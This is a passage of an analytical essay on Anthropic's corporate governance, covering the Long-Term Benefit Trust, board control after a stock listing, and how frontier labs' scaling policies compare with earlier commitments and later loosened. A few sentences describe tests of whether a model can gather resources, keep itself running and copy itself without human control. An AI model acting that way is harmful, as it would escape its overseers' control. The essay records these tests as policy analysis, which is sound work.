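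An accountant can check whether a company has reached $6 billion, unlike "AGI" in DeepMind's contract or "a better-than-even chance" in OpenAI's charter. Because money buys computing power, the threshold is also a very rough measure of capability, but a laboratory that found a much cheaper way to train models could build a dangerous one after raising $3 billion. Anthropic's reason for the gradual increase was that a company's effects on society tend to grow as it matures, so checks on it become more important. When Anthropic reached the threshold, the only consequence was a change in who elected the board, and the company did not have to add any safeguards.

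AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the original version of Stein-Perlman's post, dated the last step to November 2024. Anthropic had evidently raised the money by that spring, three years before the deadline.

The Trust has room for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company. They can request any information reasonably appropriate to their work, though Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' secrets. The certificate also required Anthropic to give the Trust five days' notice before transferring stock with half or more of the voting power. Stein-Perlman thought he would have preferred notice of transfers starting at 2%.

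### How stockholders could change the Trust

In 2023 Anthropic said that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and that the majorities required would grow with the Trust's power. It didn't give figures in the announcement, but Stein-Perlman found some in the certificate.

Until November 2025, stockholders could change the Trust's powers in the certificate with 75% of all votes, excluding the Trust's own, or with a simple majority in each of three groups (the founders, the investors from the first funding round, and later investors with voting shares). That month, the overall threshold rose to 85%, and the alternative changed to require 75% of the founders' votes, half of the first-round investors' votes and 75% of the later investors' votes.

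Suppose the founders had 40 votes, the first-round investors 10 and the later investors 50. Before November 2025, 53 of the 100 votes would have been enough, if 21 came from the founders, 6 from the first-round investors and 26 from the later investors. After that, the total would have been 73, with 30, 5 and 38 from the same groups. Most readers wouldn't call 53 votes in 100 a large supermajority, and Stein-Perlman wrote that if Anthropic had these rules in mind, its description was misleading.

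The group vote also gave Tallinn and the other 2021 investors some lasting influence. If most of them objected to weakening the Trust, the other stockholders needed 75% of all votes, and later 85%, to do it.

The certificate gave the Trust stronger protection by also requiring at least 75% of the directors, or four out of five, to approve a reduction in its power. Once the Trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have had to agree. But a separate Trust Agreement sets out how the Trust works, and Anthropic hadn't published it, so Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether it offered an easier way to bypass the trustees.

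### Directors, trustees and the stock listing

The Trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce that it had chosen Jay Kreps until May 2024. By then, two of the five original trustees had left, including Paul Christiano, and the Trust hadn't replaced them.

By January 2026 the Trust had elected at least two directors, Jay Kreps and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, according to Anthropic (2026). The board has since grown, and Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Trust can now elect four of the seven directors. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, probably hold the Trust's other two seats. Both sit on the board's safety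 and risk committee.

The listing gave the founders more formal power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the founders receive a single Class F share through a company they own together. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The founders can therefore fill those seats if they vote together.

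Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use this share, so Dario Amodei needs three others to agree with him. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the share can lapse after a long transition if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. The Trust would then keep its seats, and ordinary stockholders would elect the rest.

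The Trust's control of most board seats also exempts Anthropic from some Nasdaq rules. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating and corporate governance committee, which would otherwise have to be independent.

### Delaying a profitable model

Suppose that in December 2026 Anthropic has a new model ready to sell, but its testers think the model might help a novice make a biological weapon. Adding better safeguards would delay the release by three months and cost $3 billion in sales. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the loss would be serious but not ruinous.

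The board decides by majority, so the four directors elected by the Trust can delay a model's release if they all vote to do so. The founders can't overrule them with their Class F share, because stockholders don't vote on product releases.

If one of the four sides with the three other directors, the board votes 4 to 3 for release. The trustees can object, but they can't order a delay. They also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can replace the director who sided with the other three, and the new board could then withdraw the model or replace Amodei, but by then somebody may already have used the model to make the weapon.

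An investor who thinks the delay wasted $3 billion can sue if she holds enough stock. She would probably lose, because the directors could point to the testers' report and to the company's warning, in its filing, that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose.

If the board releases the model, a charity concerned about AI could buy shares and sue, claiming that the directors neglected the people at risk. At the offering price of $83, it would need about 24,000 shares to reach $2 million. But the charity would face the same business judgment rule as the angry investor. It might win if the directors had never opened the report, but probably not if they had read it, discussed it carefully and decided to take the risk.

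The table compares this case with the position in August 2022, when Anthropic was deciding what to do with Claude.

| | August 2022 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a delay | A board without any directors elected by the Committee | A board of seven, four of them elected by the Trust |
| Who can replace directors | Stockholders | The Trust for four, stockholders for three |
| Who can sue over the balancing duty | Stockholders with 2% of the shares | Stockholders with 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less |
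| What the public can do under that duty | Nothing | Nothing, without buying shares |

The listing made it much easier for a concerned stockholder to sue. At the offering price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 2% stake would have cost $22 billion. Before the listing, a charity would also have had to find someone willing and able to sell it private shares.

Neither the certificate of incorporation nor the Trust makes the testers' report binding. Only the scaling policy might oblige Anthropic to wait, and the directors can change that policy.

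### Whether the structure is strong enough

Critics have asked who would discipline the trustees. Morley and his co-authors say that the company can enforce the Trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this "curious" for a body meant to restrain the pursuit of profit. Stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they have little reason to sue trustees who allow a dangerous, profitable release. Stein-Perlman had worried that investors could use the same provision to undermine the Trust. He later reported that an independent person had told him it was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules.

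It is also unclear whether trustees on one-year terms will stand up to the company. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter cites research suggesting that companies owned by foundations do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners". Trustees who serve a year at a time may never feel that way. The designers wanted short terms so that the trustees would often have to judge each other's work.

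The trustees' expertise has also changed. The original five included Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to Anthropic, the trustees after its most recent appointment are Neil Buddy Shah (global health), Richard Fontaine (national security), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (law) and Ben Bernanke (economics). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This is a little unfair to Cuéllar, who helped lead a Californian working group on the most advanced AI models. Still, the trustees would probably depend on Anthropic's own scientists to judge whether a test for biological weapons was good enough.

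Anthropic's early funding raises a different concern. Sam Bankman-Fried led the 2022 round before the Committee had elected anybody. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November, a court later convicted him of fraud, and the administrators sold his company's stake in Anthropic to repay its creditors. Anthropic could look for investors who shared its worries, but it couldn't ensure that later owners of their stakes would too. Bankman-Fried had also been a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Most of the first trustees had ties to the movement, so critics could reasonably ask whether they were independent of the circle that had financed the company. That objection is weaker now, because Shah is the only one of the first five trustees who remains.

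The designers can reply that the Trust was built for this problem. Even if the investors change, they can't elect a majority of the board. The designers rely on directors' incentives more than on lawsuits, since a director whom the Trust can remove has a reason to take safety seriously. Morley and his co-authors also defend the stockholders' power to change the Trust as a failsafe, because nobody had tried such a structure before and somebody would need to be able to fix it if the trustees behaved badly or the design was flawed. Anthropic itself called the Trust an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend it to others.

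The Trust needs a failsafe, but stockholders are most likely to use it when the trustees have blocked something valuable. Blocking it might be a mistake, or it might be the decision the Trust was created to make. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust under the new structure. They may be the stockholders who care most about safety. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they would personally gain from a reckless release. But their careers, colleagues and large shareholdings also depend on the company's success.

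The *Harvard Law Review* chapter calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits "superstakeholders" and considers them a greater threat to an AI company's mission than ordinary stockholders. Its main example is OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, and Altman returned within days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but couldn't keep the company together without him. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat if its directors dismissed Amodei for releasing a dangerous model.

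Google and Amazon, which supply Anthropic with computing power, each own a stake in it worth more than $100 billion. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It must pay $69.8 billion of this within a year, slightly more than four times what it earned in the third quarter of 2026. A long pause in sales would therefore put great pressure on any board, whoever had elected it. But the directors could afford to delay one model by three months if they wanted to, because Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public.

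## The early commitments beside the policies adopted from 2023

Anthropic's scaling policy of September 2023 required the company, at least on paper, to withhold a dangerous model, which its incorporation documents did not. Within eight months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies. If these policies grew out of the founders' earlier promises, the policies and promises should have more in common than worry about AI. Companies whose founders feared AI should also have adopted such policies sooner than others, or written stricter ones.

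### How the first policies filled the four parts

Anthropic (2023) restricted its policy to catastrophes, meaning events that wouldn't have happened without an AI model and are on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2.

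A model would reach level 3 if it made a deliberate catastrophe substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. It would also reach level 3 if it completed half the tasks in a set that tested whether it could gather resources and keep itself running when no human was trying to stop it. Anyone could check the second threshold because it was a number, but the first depended on what experts meant by "substantially".

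Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months, and whenever it had increased a model's effective compute fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger.

Suppose that a model will become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the tests should give a warning from 100 units onward. Leaving the quarterly tests aside, the worst case is that Anthropic tests the model at 99 units and finds nothing. The next test comes at 396 units, about a third below the dangerous level. If Anthropic tested only after every eightfold increase, the next test would come at 792 units, which is too late. The scheme works only if Anthropic has guessed correctly where the danger begins.

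Anthropic promised to pause training if a test gave a warning and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready. It would check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, it would not resume until it had defined the next level and protected the model against theft. It also promised not to release a level 3 model unless leading experts had spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get seriously useful help from it and had failed.

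OpenAI's framework followed in December. In Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), Aleksander Madry, who led the work, explained the reason for it by saying, "We really need to have science". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four risks for OpenAI to track: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI would test its models at least every time effective compute doubled and rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical.

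Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company could release a model only if it scored medium or lower on every risk with safeguards in place, and could keep developing it only if it scored high or lower. Anthropic, by contrast, set a model's level by what it could do without safeguards, because anyone who stole the model could easily train them away. OpenAI dealt with theft separately, by requiring tighter security for any model that scored high or critical before safeguards.

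Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. It listed "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research, such as the ability to help an amateur carry out a severe cyberattack. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model reached a warning threshold in these tests, the company would draw up a response plan, but the framework left the contents of that plan mostly unspecified.

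### The early commitments scored

The table scores the early commitments on the same four parts, and on enforcement. The last row gives Anthropic's 2023 policy for comparison.

| Commitment | Capability | Threshold | Test | Action | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's AGI clause, from the 2014 sale | Yes: AGI | No | No | Partly: the Ethics Board takes control | A contract between DeepMind and its future owner |
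| DeepMind's weapons condition, 2014 | No | No | No | Yes: no military use | A condition of the sale |
| OpenAI's promise of openness, 2015 | No | No | No | Partly: encourage publication, share patents | None |
| OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, 2018 | Yes: AGI | Yes: an even chance within two years | No | Yes: stop competing and assist | Almost none outside OpenAI |
| GPT-2's staged release, 2019 | Yes: convincing text | No | Yes: reader surveys, detectors, monitoring | Partly: delay the larger versions | None |
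| GPT-3's restricted access, 2020 | No | No | No | Partly: refuse risky applications | OpenAI's control of the interface |
| Anthropic's incorporation and Committee, 2021 | No | No | No | No | Delaware law and the election of directors |
| Anthropic's delay of Claude, 2022 | Partly: a lead over public models | No | Partly: internal safety testing | Yes: delay release | None |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | Yes: catastrophic misuse, self-replication | Partly: one number, one judgement | Yes: on a fixed schedule | Yes: pause training or release | The board, after consulting the Trust |

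By the end of 2019 OpenAI had used every part of a capability gate, but never all in the same commitment. Its charter included a capability, a threshold and an action, and its staged release of GPT-2 included tests. Nobody at the company seems to have proposed using test results to decide what the charter required.

The main novelty of 2023 was that the scaling policies committed companies in advance to act on unwelcome evaluation results. OpenAI had judged in 2021 that Codex didn't make malware materially easier to write, but it hadn't promised to do anything if it found otherwise.

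Anthropic's policy was also new in applying to training. The early commitments had mostly concerned releasing a finished model or controlling a finished AGI. Anthropic reasoned in 2023 that merely possessing a dangerous model was a risk, since somebody might steal it. Hassabis had suggested a pause in development in 2022 but hadn't promised one.

A third change was in a footnote to the policy, where Anthropic wrote that it would measure danger without counting what other companies' language models could already do, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Six months earlier, it had explained the release of Claude by saying that competitors had nearly caught up. Under the new policy, competitors' progress would no longer justify a missing safeguard.

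Many of the other elements of the policies adopted from 2023 were older. OpenAI had given outsiders early access to GPT-2, restricted customers' use of GPT-3 and expressed concern in its charter about a competitive race. The idea of matching precautions to the level of danger came from biology laboratories, which had used it for decades.

The policies adopted from 2023 were probably new in part because the technology had advanced. Nobody needed to test whether GPT-2 could rent a server and copy itself. By 2023 models could at least attempt such tasks, and ARC Evals, now METR, had begun testing models on them. The most important part of the policies therefore came from evaluators, most of whom were not founders of any of the three laboratories.

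### What the authors credited

Anthropic's acknowledgments point to sources other than DeepMind's contract, OpenAI's charter or the staged release of GPT-2. Citing one of these in a scaling policy would be the simplest evidence that the policy grew out of the early commitments. In its policy, Anthropic credited Paul Christiano, ARC Evals, and government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. In its announcement, it recognised ARC Evals' leadership in "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired its own. It also noted that many of its level 2 precautions overlapped with promises that it and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023.

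One early commitment, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, does have a place in the policy. Anthropic had to consult the Trust before changing the policy and give it a report every quarter. The Trust, planned in 2021 as a Committee, now had a policy to oversee, although the founders hadn't designed it for that purpose.

OpenAI presented its framework as an extension of work it was already doing. In an update for the British government's AI safety summit in autumn 2023, it listed examples of that work, including its safety teams and a joint board with Microsoft that had to approve any model "above a certain capability threshold" before either company released it. The list didn't include the charter or GPT-2.

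The joint board deserves more attention than it usually gets. If the two companies set it up before ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI had some kind of capability gate before 2023 and shared it with a company whose leaders were not known for fearing AI. But outsiders can't easily check the gate because its threshold is unpublished.

A lack of citations is only weak evidence that the later policies did not descend from the early commitments. Anthropic was unlikely to credit the charter of OpenAI, the rival its founders had left, and companies seldom explain where their internal rules come from. The best testimony for descent is still an Anthropic co-founder's recollection that he and Christiano discussed thresholds in late 2022. His account connects a founder to the policy, but not to any earlier promise.

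Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims a different kind of continuity. He writes that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers build it, and that this belief led to Anthropic's founding. In his account, a careful company could set an example, and competition for staff and customers would push others to follow. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them.

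This theory gives Anthropic a reason to publish a scaling policy, because other companies can't copy a private one. It gives equally good reasons to publish safety research or adopt an unusual corporate structure. Amodei also wrote the essay almost six years after the company's founding, while promoting legislation. The essay suggests that he wanted Anthropic to influence its competitors, but it provides little evidence about whether he had capability gates in mind in 2021.

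### Companies without frightened founders

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google's founders hadn't warned of human extinction, and the protesters mostly objected to war. Their pressure led to a ban on certain uses, which matched their concern and applied to weak and strong models alike. This example shows that a company can restrict its AI without fearing AGI, but not that it would adopt a capability gate without that fear.

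The Seoul commitments are a better test. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, promised at a summit in South Korea to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them.

| Company | Founder who had voiced fear of advanced AI | First framework | What it required for the most dangerous models |
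|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | September 2023 | Pause training until safeguards are ready |
| OpenAI | Yes | December 2023 | Stop development if safeguards leave a critical risk |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's founders | May 2024 | Draw up a response plan |
| Meta | No | February 2025 | Stop development |
| Microsoft | Bill Gates, in 2015 | February 2025 | Pause if it can't reduce the risk enough |
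| Amazon | No | February 2025 | Withhold the model until safeguards are ready |
| xAI | Yes | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | Release only if the model rarely answers restricted requests |

Meta and Amazon published safety policies without a founder known for fearing AI, so a company can adopt a policy without such a founder. But both published theirs in the last days before a deadline, and they had existing policies to copy. The people who wrote the first policy were worried about catastrophe, and that fear may have been necessary to invent such policies.

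xAI shows that fear isn't sufficient. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before he started the company in 2023, and that March he had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Yet xAI produced only a draft for the Paris deadline, and missed its own date for the final version. It is fair to add that xAI was very young. It took about nineteen months to go from its public launch to a draft, while Anthropic took more than two and a half years from its founding to a policy. Anthropic had no model to follow, however, and xAI had three.

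Musk's fear of AI never clearly led him to favor safety conditions that a model must meet before a lab develops it further or releases it. In 2015 he wanted to put AI in as many hands as possible, and by 2017 he wanted control of OpenAI.

The timing of the policies is the best evidence that founders' fears mattered. The three earliest policies all came from companies with worried founders, which would have happened about 11% of the time if the seven companies had published in random order. But Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates wrote in 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence, and if Microsoft counts as a fourth such company outside Google, the figure rises to 29%. Microsoft can reasonably be included or left out, because Gates had long since stopped running the company.

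The pattern has other explanations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably had the strongest models in 2023, so governments had more reason to press them and the companies had more to test. Google DeepMind published its policy four days before the Seoul summit opened, when its staff must have known what Google was about to sign. That policy may owe as much to the summit as Meta's does. If it is excluded, the only evidence on timing comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which share a history.

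There is little sign that fear made the policies stricter. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold, which was firmer than anything in Google DeepMind's first framework. But Meta's thresholds required that a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that merely matched what criminals could get elsewhere might never reach them. Anthropic had ruled out that excuse in its footnote. Because few models would ever reach Meta's threshold, its promise could be weaker in practice than a vaguer one with a lower threshold.

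xAI's final version had some of the plainest numbers. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in twenty requests on restricted subjects such as biological weapons. This measures how well the safeguards work and not how dangerous the model's knowledge is, so xAI could satisfy it with a very capable model that somebody later steals.

Seven companies are too few to separate the effect of founders' fear from the other causes. The companies are also not fully independent cases, because staff moved between them, the same officials lobbied them and the later ones read the earlier policies. We can't learn from the policy texts how faithfully each company follows its own rules. The comparison is enough to rule out strong claims, such as that only frightened founders adopt these policies or that frightened founders always do. It isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic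 would have waited for the Seoul summit to adopt a policy if its founders had been ordinary software executives.

### How the gates loosened

Anthropic revised its first policy after thirteen months, in October 2024. The revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but changed much of how the policy worked. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the details.

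Anthropic changed the 50% score on autonomy tasks from a threshold to a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint meant more tests and faster preparation but didn't automatically require new safeguards. Altman had used the same word in 2015 for a point where the law might impose safeguards. Anthropic also allowed six months between tests instead of three and dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

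Anthropic concluded that models with those abilities didn't need level 3 protection, so the most checkable number in the first policy had been set too low. This episode fits Hassabis's doubts about thresholds set in advance. Defenders of scaling policies can reply that Anthropic found the mistake and corrected it openly, as the policy had provided.

In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each level before training models at the level below. In May it narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer had to stop some insiders, and activated level 3 safeguards for the first time. It could neither show nor rule out that its new models had crossed the biological threshold. The policy did change what Anthropic did. Anthropic (2026) credits it with forcing the company to develop classifiers, programs that block dangerous questions and answers, and says the costs were reasonable.

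The February 2026 rewrite went much further. In the autumn of 2023, Anthropic had called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. The rewrite divided the policy into plans that Anthropic would carry out regardless of what other companies did, and recommendations for the whole industry that it could not "commit to following" alone. The thresholds remained, mostly as part of those recommendations.

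Anthropic gave three reasons. Its test results were ambiguous, since models passed the quick biology tests but even a long laboratory trial hadn't settled whether they were dangerous. Governments had been slow to act. One company might also be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place, such as security good enough to stop the most capable spy agencies. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

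Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends on its competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which the February version defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If all rivals with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

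If one close rival instead has weak safeguards, neither promise applies and Anthropic may go ahead. This is the most likely case, since Amodei writes that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause has nearly the same gap. It applies when a careful rival gets ahead, and Anthropic's promise applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, so neither would slow a company that is level with a careless rival. That situation is the most dangerous one in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The leader in their model gives up exactly as much speed for safety as its lead allows, which is almost exactly what Anthropic now promises to do.

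By early 2026 all three companies had given themselves a way to loosen their safety requirements in response to a competitor's actions, Google and OpenAI earlier than Anthropic. When Google revised its framework in February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's revision of its *Preparedness Framework* that April dropped persuasion from the tracked risks and allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework still forbids the release of a model with a "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and requires safeguards during development for a model with a "Critical" capability.

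### Whether a removed gate counts against the belief

The case for counting it is that a promise to pause has value only when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic dropped the promise as that moment approached. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals pressed on, "has not yet arisen". In 2023 it had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The original policy allowed loosening only after consulting governments and in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, which is a much higher bar than ordinary commercial competition.

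Even so, the rewrite is better evidence of how binding the promise was than of whether the founders were afraid. Anthropic would have deleted the thresholds if it had decided that the risk of biological weapons was a fantasy, but it kept them, recommended that every developer adopt them, and continued its level 3 protections. It did change its view of how much one company should give up when others won't.

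That view isn't new. Anthropic's founders held back Claude in 2022 because they feared starting a race, and released it in 2023 once rivals were close. They had built the company on the idea that careful people should work at the frontier. The 2026 policy, under which the duty to wait shrinks as Anthropic's lead shrinks, resembles that reasoning more closely than the 2023 policy does. The 2023 policy's unconditional requirement to wait, which lasted 29 months, looks like the exception.

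The rewrite counts against one version of continuity, in which the founders had always believed that a dangerous capability should stop a developer whatever its rivals do. They may have believed this for a while in 2023, or hoped that other companies would follow before the commitment put them at much of a disadvantage. The rewrite fits better with a belief that a race is the main danger, which appears in OpenAI's charter, in Amodei's notes on it and in the decision about Claude. A developer with this belief could commit to stopping at a dangerous capability if all its rivals did the same, but keep going if none of them did.

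A cynic would say that this reasoning can support anything. A company that pauses only when its rivals do may never pause if they reason the same way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research group, concludes that it is better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, and the second undermines the theory that Anthropic leads by example, since competitors can copy weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones.

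In April 2026, within weeks of adopting the new text, Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to say that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises didn't cover. Later revisions let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and changed the definition of a highly capable model, which the company admitted had been hard to specify.

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and the quality of the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general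 release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on its successors.

The delay is some of the best evidence that the belief persisted after the gate was gone. Nothing in the policy clearly required it, and Anthropic's rivals were close behind. Amodei also announced it only eleven days after the company's shares began trading publicly, when slowing down was unlikely to please investors.

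But outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic lost by the delay. It used the time partly to set up computing systems that protect its models better, and a company might have needed some of those weeks anyway. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

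The delay was also a discretionary decision by Anthropic's leaders, like the one about Claude in 2022, rather than a capability gate. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard than it had at the time, but he didn't link the decision to a published test result.

Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing all AI development as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He now wants legislation that binds all developers, including requirements for outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman had also asked for a law covering all developers. Amodei makes his proposal after trying voluntary conditions on Anthropic's own development and finding them too burdensome to keep alone.

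Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it hasn't, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).
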